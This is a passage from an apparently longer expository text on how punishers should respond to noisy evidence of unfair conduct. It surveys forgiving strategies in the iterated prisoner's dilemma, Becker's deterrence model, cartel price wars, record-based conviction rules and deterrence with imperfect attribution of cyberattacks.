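In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund got the figure of 1/3 from a simulation. They drew 99 strategies at random, each defined by its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and its probability of cooperating after the other player defected. They added a near copy of tit-for-tat, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Strategies that earned more than the average grew at the expense of the rest. The strategies closest to constant defection spread first, then the near copy of tit-for-tat displaced them. Much later, the strategy closest to generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 replaced all the others.

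Sigmund stresses that the generous strategy could not have beaten the defectors without tit-for-tat. A generous player with q = 1/3 gets only 0.67 a round against a constant defector, while the defector gets 2.33, so generous players earn more than defectors only when they make up more than a third of the population. Near-tit-for-tat players earn only 2.25 from each other, but they lose almost nothing to defectors and so need to make up less than 1%. This kind of forgiveness therefore works where stricter punishers have already made defection unprofitable.

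Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that, with these payoffs and rare errors, generous players can eliminate both defectors and near-tit-for-tat players if q is below about 1/3. Somewhat above that limit, defectors can still die out, but near-tit-for-tat players survive because they now profit from their mistakes against generous players.

### Three other ways to end a feud

Generous strategies forgive regardless of who made the mistake. Under contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, the response depends on who made it. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets out the rules. Each player has a good or bad "standing". Cooperating always brings good standing. Defecting brings bad standing, unless the player was in good standing and the other was not. A contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other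 is in bad standing.

If A defects by mistake, A falls into bad standing. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects, which B can do without losing its good standing. A accepts this defection, and both then cooperate again. Each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6, so B catches up with A and each loses one point because of the mistake.

This works only if both players agree about who is in the wrong. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation as a defection. A defects and thinks it justified, B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and A takes the retaliation as a new offence. The two go back to alternating defections, each believing itself in good standing. Players also can't replace the record of standing by remembering a fixed number of past moves, because the first offence in a long feud may have happened before those moves.

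Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not require judging who is to blame. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if their moves differed. If both players use it and A defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. They recover from misread moves almost as quickly. But over the round with the mistake and the round of mutual defection, A gets 5 + 1 = 6, as much as from cooperating, while B gets 1 and bears the whole loss. A constant defector also averages 3 a round against win-stay, lose-shift, because the strategy goes back to cooperating after every round of mutual defection.

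A punisher can also wait for two defections in a row before punishing, a strategy known as tit for two tats. An isolated slip or misreading then goes unpunished, but an opponent that defects every other round also never triggers the punishment and averages 4 points per round. Many subjects in experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues showed this kind of leniency, and a punisher could extend the idea to a much longer record.

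| Response | What it must know | Opponent's gain from one deliberate defection | Recovers from a misread move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The other's last move | −1 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | The other's last move | 0 | Yes |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Both players' standing | −1 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both players' last moves | 0 | Yes |
| Tit for two tats | The other's last two moves | +2 | Yes |

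(The gains assume that the opponent then lets cooperation resume, and they ignore discounting.)

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three ways of coping with random errors in carrying out a choice: generosity, contrition, and win-stay, lose-shift. It used tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did better because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. The software for the chapter version implements the rules from the second round of Axelrod's original tournament, and is on the page *Coping With Noise* (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, 1996).

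How well contrition works depends on the kind of noise. Boerlijst and colleagues also found that it did well in evolutionary simulations where players sometimes made the wrong move by mistake but judged each other's standing correctly. With the payoff for defecting against a cooperator raised to 5.5, 79 of 100 populations that started from constant defection ended with contrite tit-for-tat or closely related strategies. Neither result is evidence that contrition works when players misread each other's moves.

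The verdict on win-stay, lose-shift conflicts with Nowak and Sigmund (1993), whose *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* found it more robust than tit-for-tat. They credited its ability to correct mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise spread and then attract defectors. The payoffs explain part of the disagreement. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a deliberate defection against win-stay, lose-shift breaks even, and any discounting of future payoffs makes it profitable. In the game of costs and benefits, Sigmund calculates that a small population of unconditional cooperators, defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players spends 90% of its time in win-stay, lose-shift when the benefit is four times the cost, but 80% of its time in defection when the benefit is only two and a half times the cost.

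A stricter version, Boerlijst and colleagues' Prudent Pavlov, does better at the standard payoffs. It defects for two rounds after a slip, then cooperates again. A deliberate defector then gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds instead of 9, and the strategy still recovers from both slips and misread moves.

### Mistakes can make cooperation stable

Noise also has a benefit for cooperation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Without mistakes, no strategy that always responds the same way to the same history is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, among tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, unconditional cooperators do equally well because nobody has cause to punish. Their numbers can drift upwards until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit.

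Mistakes can lead to any sequence of moves, so every part of a strategy may be used, as in Selten's trembling-hand construction. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a strategy can be stable when mistakes occur if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this condition, because a player whose tit-for-tat partner has just defected would do better to ignore the defection than to start a cycle of retaliation. A modified version of tit-for-tat meets the condition.

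Unconditional defection also becomes stable when players make mistakes, so mistakes make stable cooperation possible without making it likely. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same split between cooperation and defection when players took turns to move. They examined every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, at various error rates. Populations ended in constant defection, a strategy that never forgives, or a cooperative mixture in which a forgiving strategy was the most common.

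### Controlling the other side's payoff under noise

A punisher might try to fix the other side's average payoff instead of responding to each defection. Boerlijst and colleagues showed that this is possible in a long game without errors. For example, a player can cooperate with probability 2/3 after the other side has cooperated, 1/3 after mutual defection, and never after the other side has exploited it. Every opponent then averages 2 points a round, whatever it does. Similar strategies can impose any average between 1 and 3. These strategies don't deter defection, because the opponent earns the same whether or not it cooperates. In the game of costs and benefits, a generous player exactly at its limit of generosity has the same defect.

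In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a wider class, called zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Some of these are extortionate, meaning the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's even more. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) examines games in which each player sees only an unreliable private signal of the other's move. A player can still enforce a linear relation but can fix the opponent's payoff only within a narrower range. With the payoffs used here and one signal in eight wrong, the paper's equations give a range of about 1.7 to 2.3.

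Even slight noise also removes the extorter's guarantee of never earning less than its victim. A weaker form of extortion survives, in which the extorter's payoff still rises faster than the victim's, but the conditions for it become stricter as noise increases. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, proved that only zero-determinant strategies and strategies that ignore the other side's moves can enforce a linear relationship between the two payoffs when players sometimes misread each other's moves.

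### Deliberate mistakes

The main objection to forgiving more when mistakes are common is that an opponent that knows the punisher forgives accidents can defect on purpose and pretend it was an accident.

The generosity limit already accounts for faked mistakes, since its calculation assumes that the defection is deliberate. At q = 20%, an opponent that defects once and then cooperates expects 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 points over two rounds, against 6 from cooperating throughout. The punisher therefore doesn't have to judge whether a mistake was genuine, just as a responder using graded rejection doesn't have to judge whether a low offer was sincere. Tit for two tats lacks this protection because its opponent knows exactly which defections will go unpunished.

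The reply is weakest at the limit, when q is exactly 1/3. An opponent who makes a deliberate mistake then loses nothing, while the forgiver loses 1.67 points on average over the two rounds. The "pirates" from the debate about Yudkowsky's rule, who harm others whenever they lose nothing by it, would make this mistake every time. Keeping q at 10% or 20% deters pirates and loses the forgiver little when errors are rare.

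A punisher may want to forgive more readily when the other side has a plausible explanation, but a dishonest opponent can offer one too. The limit on forgiveness then applies to a good liar's chance of being forgiven, which may be much higher than the punisher's average rate of forgiveness.

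## Punishing harder when unfair conduct is hard to detect

Generosity spares agents that defect by accident, but it also lets some deliberate defectors escape punishment. Deterrence theorists worry more about letting defectors escape. They argue that if a punisher catches only some unfair acts, it must punish the ones it catches more heavily.

### Fewer convictions, larger penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction, p, and the penalty, f. An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the expected penalty, pf, so a penalty of 50 with a one-in-fifty chance of conviction deters as well as a penalty of 2 with a one-in-two chance. The first option costs less, because convicting more offenders takes more police and courts. Becker concludes that, with such offenders, society loses least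 by making p close to zero and f correspondingly large. He thinks the saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but convicted rarely.

The conclusion depends on how offenders feel about risk. Judges commonly report that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier sentence. In Becker's model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and for them halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment would lead to more offences. In most of the estimates he cites for seven American felonies, the chance of conviction has the larger effect.

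Jeremy Bentham had already written that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker accepts this when the punisher cannot change the probability of punishment, p. When the punisher can choose both p and the severity, f, Becker finds that the two often rise together, for example when an offence does more damage.

Becker's basic argument leaves out the punishment of innocent people, and how much they lose depends on why detection is poor. With the clearest signal in the opening example, inspecting half as often cuts the chance of a bad signal from 90% to 45% after unfair conduct and from 10% to 5% after fair conduct. The severity needed doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, but a fair agent still expects to lose 0.125. Heavier punishment can therefore make up for rarer inspections without increasing fair agents' expected loss. If detection is poor because the signal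 is unclear, the likelihood ratio is lower and the heavier punishment makes fair agents lose more.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a low price could mean that a firm has cheated or that customers bought less.

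The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. Once the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to the larger output it would choose without an agreement, and profits drop. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and then the firms restrict output again.

A firm that produces more than its share earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the expected loss from the added risk exactly cancels the gain from producing slightly more, so no firm ever cheats. Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak, so every price war punishes firms that did not cheat. The firms all know this because each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they learn nothing about one another's conduct from a low price.

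The firms have to fight anyway, because if they made a practice of ignoring low prices, cheating would carry no risk and no firm would have reason to restrict output. A single firm cannot gain by staying out of a price war either, because its best reply when the others produce the larger output is to do the same. The threat is therefore credible, unlike a threat to refuse $3 in a single ultimatum game.

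In this model, repeated price collapses hold the cartel together, although an observer might take them as signs that it keeps breaking down. Green and Porter suggest the American rail freight industry of the 1880s as an example. They describe a cartel with parameters close to Porter's estimates for that industry, in which 2.5% of cooperative weeks trigger a price war and each war lasts ten weeks. Such a cartel has a price war about once a year and spends a fifth of its time in one. They regard this only as presumptive evidence that the railways behaved as the model predicts.

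### Choosing the trigger and the length of the war

A lower trigger produces fewer wars, but each one must last longer. Suppose the weekly price follows a bell curve centered on 100 when every firm cooperates and on 95 when one cheats, and that a week of war costs a firm as much as it would gain from a week of cheating. The table gives the shortest war that deters cheating at two levels of noise, ignoring discounting.

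| Standard deviation of price | Trigger | Weekly chance of war if nobody cheats | Weekly chance if one firm cheats | Weeks of war needed | Honest firm's expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 7 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 85 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 11 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 80 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 80 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 15 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 60 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 58 | 1.31 |

(Losses are in units of one week's gain from cheating, before rounding the wars up to whole weeks.)

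With a standard deviation of 10, combining the lowest trigger price with the longest price war costs honest firms the least, because a very low price is better evidence of cheating than a slightly low one. In a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), David Pearce explains that milder punishment after a wider range of signals generally wastes more, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less reliably.

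If the noise doubles and the firms keep the trigger at 80, wars become seven times as frequent. If they lower the trigger to 60 to keep wars rare, each war has to last 58 weeks instead of 23.

A cartel can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Green and Porter report that, when firms are identical, the most profitable arrangement of this kind aims for less than the full monopoly profit in normal periods so that the firms can have fewer or shorter price wars.

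Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, gives a simpler version in which two firms set prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. In any period there is a probability α that no customers come at all. A firm that sells nothing therefore cannot tell whether its rival undercut it, and the two firms respond with a war of T periods. With a discount factor of δ, cheating does not pay as long as

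2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the shortest wars that satisfy this condition are as follows.

| Chance of no customers, α | Length of war, T | Share of periods spent at war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 17% |
| 30% | 3 | 47% |
| 40% | 6 | 71% |
| 45% | 15 | 87% |

If α is above about 47%, even a permanent price war would not deter cheating. More patient firms can tolerate a slightly higher α, but none can sustain the agreement once α reaches one half.

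### A limit that patience cannot raise

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) found a general limit behind results like this. Wolitzky (2024) derives it in *Lectures 5—6* for two partners who each choose whether to work or shirk. Each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1, so the gain from shirking is g = 1. The partners cannot see each other's effort, only a shared signal that is more likely to be bad if either of them shirks.

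Suppose both partners stop working forever after the first bad signal. If the signal is bad 10% of the time when both work, each averages 1.05 per round at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.18 at 0.99. More patient partners do worse because a false alarm is certain to end the cooperation eventually, and they care more about the rounds after that.

They do better by using a shared random device to forgive most bad signals, ending cooperation just often enough to deter shirking. The expected loss after a bad signal then equals the minimum severity from the deterrence inequality, and false alarms cost each partner g/(ℓ − 1) per round on average. The best payoff they can sustain is therefore

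cooperative payoff − g/(ℓ − 1).

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, but the partners must be patient enough for the threat to work. More patient partners can end cooperation less often, but they lose more when it ends, and the two effects cancel. With a likelihood ratio of 9, partners can forgive 93% of bad signals at a discount factor of 0.9 and 99.3% at 0.99, and their average payoff is 1.875 in both cases.

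For the three signals in the opening example, the results are:

| Likelihood ratio, ℓ | Loss from false punishment | Best sustainable payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 2.33 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.22 | 4.5 | None above 0 |

In the last row the formula gives −2.5, which is worse than shirking from the start. Partners can threaten each other with nothing worse than the loss of future cooperation, and so many false alarms would make that cooperation worthless.

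The same reasoning explains the limit in Ellison's price wars. In that model, a firm's gain from cheating equals its cooperative profit, and the likelihood ratio is 1/α. When α is one half, firms lose as much from false punishment as they earn from cooperation.

Noise also reduces how much the partners can forgive, as it did for generous tit-for-tat. At a discount factor of 0.9, the share of bad signals they can forgive falls from 93% to 78% when the likelihood ratio drops to 2.33.

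Abreu and colleagues found that when players are already patient, shortening either the time between decisions or the delay before players see accumulated signals reduces the possibilities for cooperation. Players must then respond to each small piece of evidence separately, so they have less to go on each time.

### Moving value instead of destroying it

This limit applies when punishment hurts both players. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed how players can avoid it if the signals reveal who deviated. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must not produce the same public signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. Their result is a folk theorem, meaning that under such conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others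 could hold that player down to.

In Wolitzky's partnership, transfers between the partners can sustain cooperation even with the poor signal that ruled it out before. Suppose each partner now has a separate signal, which is bad 45% of the time if that partner works and 55% of the time if it shirks. A partner whose signal is bad gives the other 10 points. Shirking gains 1 point but makes this transfer 10 percentage points more likely, which loses 1 point on average, so there is no net gain. When both partners work, each gives and receives 4.5 points per round on average, so each still has an average payoff of the full 2. At a discount factor of 7/8, future cooperation is worth 14 points, so a partner does better to give the 10 points than to refuse and lose the partnership.

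Payments cannot solve the problem when there is only one shared signal. If a bad signal made the first partner pay the second, the second would have a reason to shirk to make a bad signal more likely.

Money is not essential, since a cartel can, as Ellison explains, shift market share from the firms that appear to have cheated to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, a player can make amends by cooperating while the other defects, as in contrite tit-for-tat. The offender then loses 3 points compared with mutual cooperation and the other player gains 2, so only 1 point is wasted. Mutual defection takes only 2 points from the offender and wastes 4, which is six times as much waste per point of punishment.

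Becker makes a similar distinction between fines, which cause society almost no loss because someone else receives the money, and prison, where society loses more than the prisoner does. Refusing a $3 offer is like prison in that nobody receives what the proposer loses.

This escape depends on what the players can observe. In the noisy experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, subjects could tell which player had defected, which was enough to satisfy the folk theorem's conditions. Firms that see only a common price cannot tell from it who cheated. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study cartels whose members can see one another's sales but not prices, and mention firms that hired international accountants to audit their sales reports. Such audits are worth paying for if they let a cartel punish one firm instead of starting a price war.

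Identifying individuals matters even more in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky show in *Repeated games with many players* that cooperation is impossible if the signals carry too little information per player relative to how impatient the players are. They also conclude that, for realistic numbers, large groups cannot rely on collective punishment.

### Objections to severe punishment

Penalties have a maximum. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and a price war cannot destroy more than the cartel's future profits. Even when the law allows a very heavy penalty, the punisher may not impose it. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very high, and that English courts once could impose the death penalty for lesser crimes but seldom did. A harsher law may therefore not lead to harsher punishment. Becker's model can count juries' reluctance as a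 cost of conviction, in which case the best policy may combine a moderate penalty with better detection. A punisher that has reached the maximum and cannot improve detection has to reduce the temptation to act unfairly or tolerate some unfairness.

Severe punishment also falls on innocent agents, and in the cartel model it falls only on them. Its defenders can reply that the firms accept this risk in advance because each expects to earn more with the price wars than without the agreement. This is a good reply for a group whose members share the benefits of cooperation, but it is much weaker for a proposer who sincerely thinks $3 is fair, or for a country that suffers retaliation after an ambiguous attack, since neither agreed to the arrangement. Becker raises the related concern that when convictions are rare and penalties heavy, a few unlucky offenders bear the punishment for everyone else's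 offences. A society that dislikes this has a reason to convict more often and punish less severely.

Another difficulty is renegotiation. When the price falls below the trigger, all the firms know that nobody cheated, and all would gain by calling off the price war. Green and Porter show that a firm cannot gain by holding back alone, and that ignoring every low price would destroy the agreement, but they do not rule out the firms agreeing to skip this war and be strict next time. If the firms expect to do that whenever a war is due, the threat no longer deters anyone. Punishments that transfer value are less vulnerable to renegotiation, because the player who is owed a payment has a reason to insist on it.

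Finally, if small offences already carry the maximum penalty, an offender has no reason to stop at a small one. Suppose a small offence gains 1, a large one gains 3, the punisher catches either with probability 10%, and the highest possible penalty is 30. Punishing both at 30 deters small offences by a wide margin, but anyone who commits one anyway can gain 2 more by choosing the large offence instead, at no added risk. To prevent this, the penalties must differ by at least 20, so the penalty for the small offence can be at most 10, which is also the minimum needed to deter it.

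The problem is smaller when larger offences are easier to detect. In the cartel model every price war has the same length, but a firm that overproduces by more pushes the price down further and makes a war more likely. Green and Porter add that a cartel could make the length of the war depend on how far the price fell.

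## Punishing only when the evidence is strong

Becker argues for making every penalty heavier when offenders are hard to catch. But the evidence is clearer in some cases than in others, and a punisher can save its severe penalties for the clear ones. Lando (2005) proposes this for criminal courts in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight*. Lando argues that when sanctions are costly, varying them with the weight of the evidence can deter as much crime with fewer resources.

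Suppose unfair conduct leaves a clear sign 40% of the time and a faint sign another 40%, while fair conduct leaves a clear sign 2% of the time and a faint one 20%. By the deterrence inequality, a punisher that responds to either sign needs a severity of 1.72 to cancel a gain of 1, and a fair agent loses 0.38 on average. A punisher that responds only to clear signs needs a severity of 2.63, but a fair agent loses only 0.05 on average. The penalty is about 50% larger, but the fair agent's average loss is about a seventh as large because it is punished 2% of the time instead of 22%.

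Lando also considers the objection that such a policy is inherently unfair, since two people who committed the same crime may get different sentences. The objection matters more in criminal law, where a sentence also expresses blame, than in bargaining, where the aim is usually just to deter.

### Judging an offender by its record

A long record can be strong evidence even though one incident is often weak evidence. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed*, studies acts that people may commit deliberately or by accident, such as leaving income off a tax return. In his model, an individual decides whether to commit the act, and if they refrain, it still happens by accident with probability α. The authorities discover every act but can't tell which were deliberate, and they announce in advance whether they will punish.

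If this happens only once, the authorities must either punish everyone who commits the act (strict liability) or punish nobody (licence). The table uses Rubinstein's illustrative payoffs and an accident rate of 10%.

| Policy | Individual's choice | Society gets | Individual gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish every act | Refrains | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Punish no act | Commits the act | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Punish no act | Refrains | 3.9 | 3.1 |

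Both sides would prefer the last row to strict liability. But in a single round, an individual who expects no punishment commits the act.

If the situation repeats endlessly, the authorities can achieve the last row by looking at the individual's record. After t rounds, they punish a new act only if the act occurred in more than a share

α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t)

of the earlier rounds, where k is any constant greater than 1. The penalty itself never changes. Rubinstein proves that the individual can then do no better than never to offend deliberately. With α at 10% and k just above 1, the rule works out as follows.

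| Rounds so far | Threshold | Chance that an honest record exceeds it | Deliberate offences that fit under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 11.9% | 2.8% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 10.6% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 1.4% | 230 |

(The last column assumes an average number of accidents.)

The margin comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the average of many independent random events strays from its expected value. It guarantees that an honest individual's record will exceed the threshold only a finite number of times, so the authorities punish only finitely many accidents, rather than all of them as they would under strict liability.

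Someone could exploit a constant margin. If the threshold stayed at 15%, they could offend deliberately in 3% of all rounds, keep their recorded offence rate at about 13%, and be punished only a finite number of times. Under the shrinking margin, the number of deliberate offences that fit under the threshold keeps growing, but their share falls from 6% of the first 100 rounds to 0.2% of the first 100,000, so the gain per round falls towards zero.

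With no margin, an honest individual's record would be above the threshold about half the time, and the authorities would never stop punishing accidents. They would also never stop if k were less than 1, because the margin would shrink too fast. A margin that shrinks more slowly than Rubinstein's also works, provided it still tends to zero.

Rubinstein also considers authorities who discover an act only with probability β. The threshold then approaches αβ instead of α, so it falls towards 5% if they discover half of all acts. In Becker's argument, poor detection raises the penalty instead of lowering the threshold.

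The rule depends on knowing the accident rate. Suppose the authorities believe it is 10%, but one honest person has accidents 12% of the time. After about 1,000 rounds, the rule's margin above 10% falls below two percentage points, and the authorities punish most of this person's accidents after that. Someone whose true rate is 8% can get away with offending deliberately in about 2% of rounds indefinitely.

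Rasmusen (2001) points out that the model is limited by its assumption that an individual gains as much from an accidental act as from a deliberate one. This makes sense for underpaid tax, but not when the authorities punish someone for an act that never happened. The model therefore fits cases where someone acts by accident better than cases where the authorities misread what someone did.

Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, apply the same idea to an insurer that cannot see how carefully its customers look after their property. A fully insured customer has no immediate reason to take care. The insurer can restore that reason by basing the price on past claims, and Rubinstein and Yaari use this to explain why insurers give discounts for a good claims record. In Rubinstein's earlier model, only the intention behind the action was hidden.

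### When players discount the future

Rubinstein's players care only about their long-run average payoff, so what happens in the first million rounds doesn't matter to them. A player who discounts the future would value the early offences that the rule leaves unpunished. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, notes that strategies like Rubinstein's do not seem to work for such players and proposes review strategies instead. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, had already shown that long but finite relationships can come close to efficiency if the players accept slightly less than the most they could get.

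In the 1985 model, a principal pays an agent for work whose results depend partly on luck. The principal sees only whether each round ends in success or failure. It pays a constant wage for R rounds and then counts the successes. The agent passes this review with at least Ra − B successes, where a is the probability that an agent who works properly succeeds in a given round and B is an allowance for bad luck. If the agent passes, a new review period begins immediately. If not, both sides stop cooperating for M rounds before starting again.

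Radner makes the allowance grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. Suppose a hard-working agent succeeds 90% of the time. With 100 rounds and a pass mark of 85, it fails 4% of its reviews. With 1,000 rounds and a pass mark of 880, it fails fewer than 2%, even though the allowance has fallen from 5% of the rounds to 2%. Longer reviews reduce false punishment and allow less shirking, but they also delay the penalty. Radner proves that players who are patient enough can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

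The agent also has to deter the principal from underpaying, which it does by threatening to stop cooperating for a long time. The principal may want to underpay when the agent has almost met its quota, because the agent then has little reason to keep working hard.

An agent that has met its quota can slack off until the review period ends, and one that is too far behind to meet it can stop trying. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes beyond the quota and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. Because honest agents rarely fall far short, the longer penalty would make punishment harsher when the evidence is stronger, as Lando recommends. Radner thinks these changes would improve efficiency but does not know whether they would achieve the best possible result.

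Waiting for more evidence helps because a single penalty can deter unfair conduct in several rounds. The clearest signal in the opening example is bad 90% of the time after unfair conduct and 10% of the time after fair conduct. Suppose the punisher punishes only if every signal in a block of rounds is bad, and the agent doesn't see the signals until the block ends. If the agent gains 1 from each unfair act and we ignore discounting, the figures are as follows.

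| Rounds in the block | Chance of punishing a fair agent | Severity needed | Fair agent's expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1% | 12.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 125 | 0.042 |

The fair agent expects to lose 0.125 per block whatever the block's length, so longer blocks spread the loss over more rounds. But each additional round multiplies the severity needed by ten, and a punisher that can take at most 100 from the agent cannot use blocks of three. The agent must also not learn the signals before the block ends, because once it knows that one was good, it can act unfairly for the rest of the block without risk.

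Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that patient partners can use such delays to avoid the limit on cooperation described in the previous section. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, show that the benefit is small when players are patient and can transfer value to each other instead of destroying it. Pooling evidence makes it more precise but requires larger rewards and penalties, which leave less scope for such transfers, and the two effects nearly cancel. In games with finitely many actions, players who respond to each signal immediately waste roughly a tenth as much at a discount factor of 0.9999 as at 0.99. Over the same range, pooling can reduce the waste by at most a further factor of about 1.4. Waiting is therefore most useful when punishment can only destroy value, as refusing an offer does.

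### When there are several suspects

Judging by a record requires knowing whose record it is. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender that faces several possible cyberattackers and can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party had simulated it.
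- A detection failure occurs when the defender misses a real attack. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- Misidentification occurs when the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

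In the model, at most one attacker has an opportunity to strike. An attacker gains x from striking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It strikes if x is greater than the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. This is the deterrence inequality with L set to 1. The defender gets y from retaliating against the culprit and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent party, so it retaliates when it believes the probability that a suspect is guilty is greater than 1 − y.

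When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others can become less likely to face retaliation. Suppose A and B are the only suspects, and the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. If they attack equally often, evidence against A means there is an 80% chance that A is guilty. If B starts attacking three times as often as A, the same evidence means there is only a 57% chance. A defender that requires 75% confidence will then stop retaliating against A, which gives A a reason to attack more too.

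Baliga and colleagues give false-flag operations as an example of this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a likely suspect because of its earlier attacks. In their model, attackers prefer to imitate aggressive states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

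The sheltering effect doesn't lead to a runaway increase in attacks. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others, so if all of them double their attacks, none becomes less suspect. The model always has exactly one equilibrium. But a defender that concentrates on its main rivals and ignores minor ones lets the minor ones attack more freely, which makes the main rivals less suspect.

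### Better evidence can lead to more attacks

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided the defender correctly identifies who carried out the newly detected ones or the improvement does not affect how well it identifies attackers. But missing an attack can be better than detecting it without enough evidence to retaliate against the culprit, because the detected attack makes the evidence against other suspects less reliable.

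Detecting more attacks can backfire when the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give an example with two possible attackers, A and B, and a defender that retaliates only when it is more than 75% confident. The defender misses a third of each attacker's attacks. All of A's detected attacks leave evidence against A, and so do half of B's. The other half of B's detected attacks clearly identify B. The defender retaliates against whichever attacker the evidence indicates. A attacks at 80% of its opportunities, and B at 50%.

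The defender then learns to detect the strikes by A that it used to miss, but they look like B's work. When the evidence points to B, the probability that B is guilty is now only 38%, so the defender stops retaliating against B, and B attacks at every opportunity. More of the strikes that look like A's work now come from B, so the probability that A is guilty when the evidence points to A falls from 76% to 62%. The defender then stops retaliating against A too, and in the new equilibrium both attack whenever they can.

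Better evidence can backfire even with a single attacker. Suppose a warning follows 75% of attacks and 25% of periods without an attack. The attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and the defender retaliates only if the attacker is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of warnings.

Now suppose the defender discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. The snippet proves guilt, but a warning without it becomes weaker evidence, only twice as likely after an attack as after no attack, instead of three times. In the new equilibrium, the attacker attacks a third of the time, which is as often as it can before such a warning makes its guilt more likely than not. The defender retaliates after only a third of the warnings without a snippet.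 In each period, the probability that the defender retaliates when there was no attack falls from 12.5% to 5.6%, so the discovery makes retaliation more accurate. But if attacks are harmful enough, the defender would have been better off without the discovery.

### Committing to a response in advance

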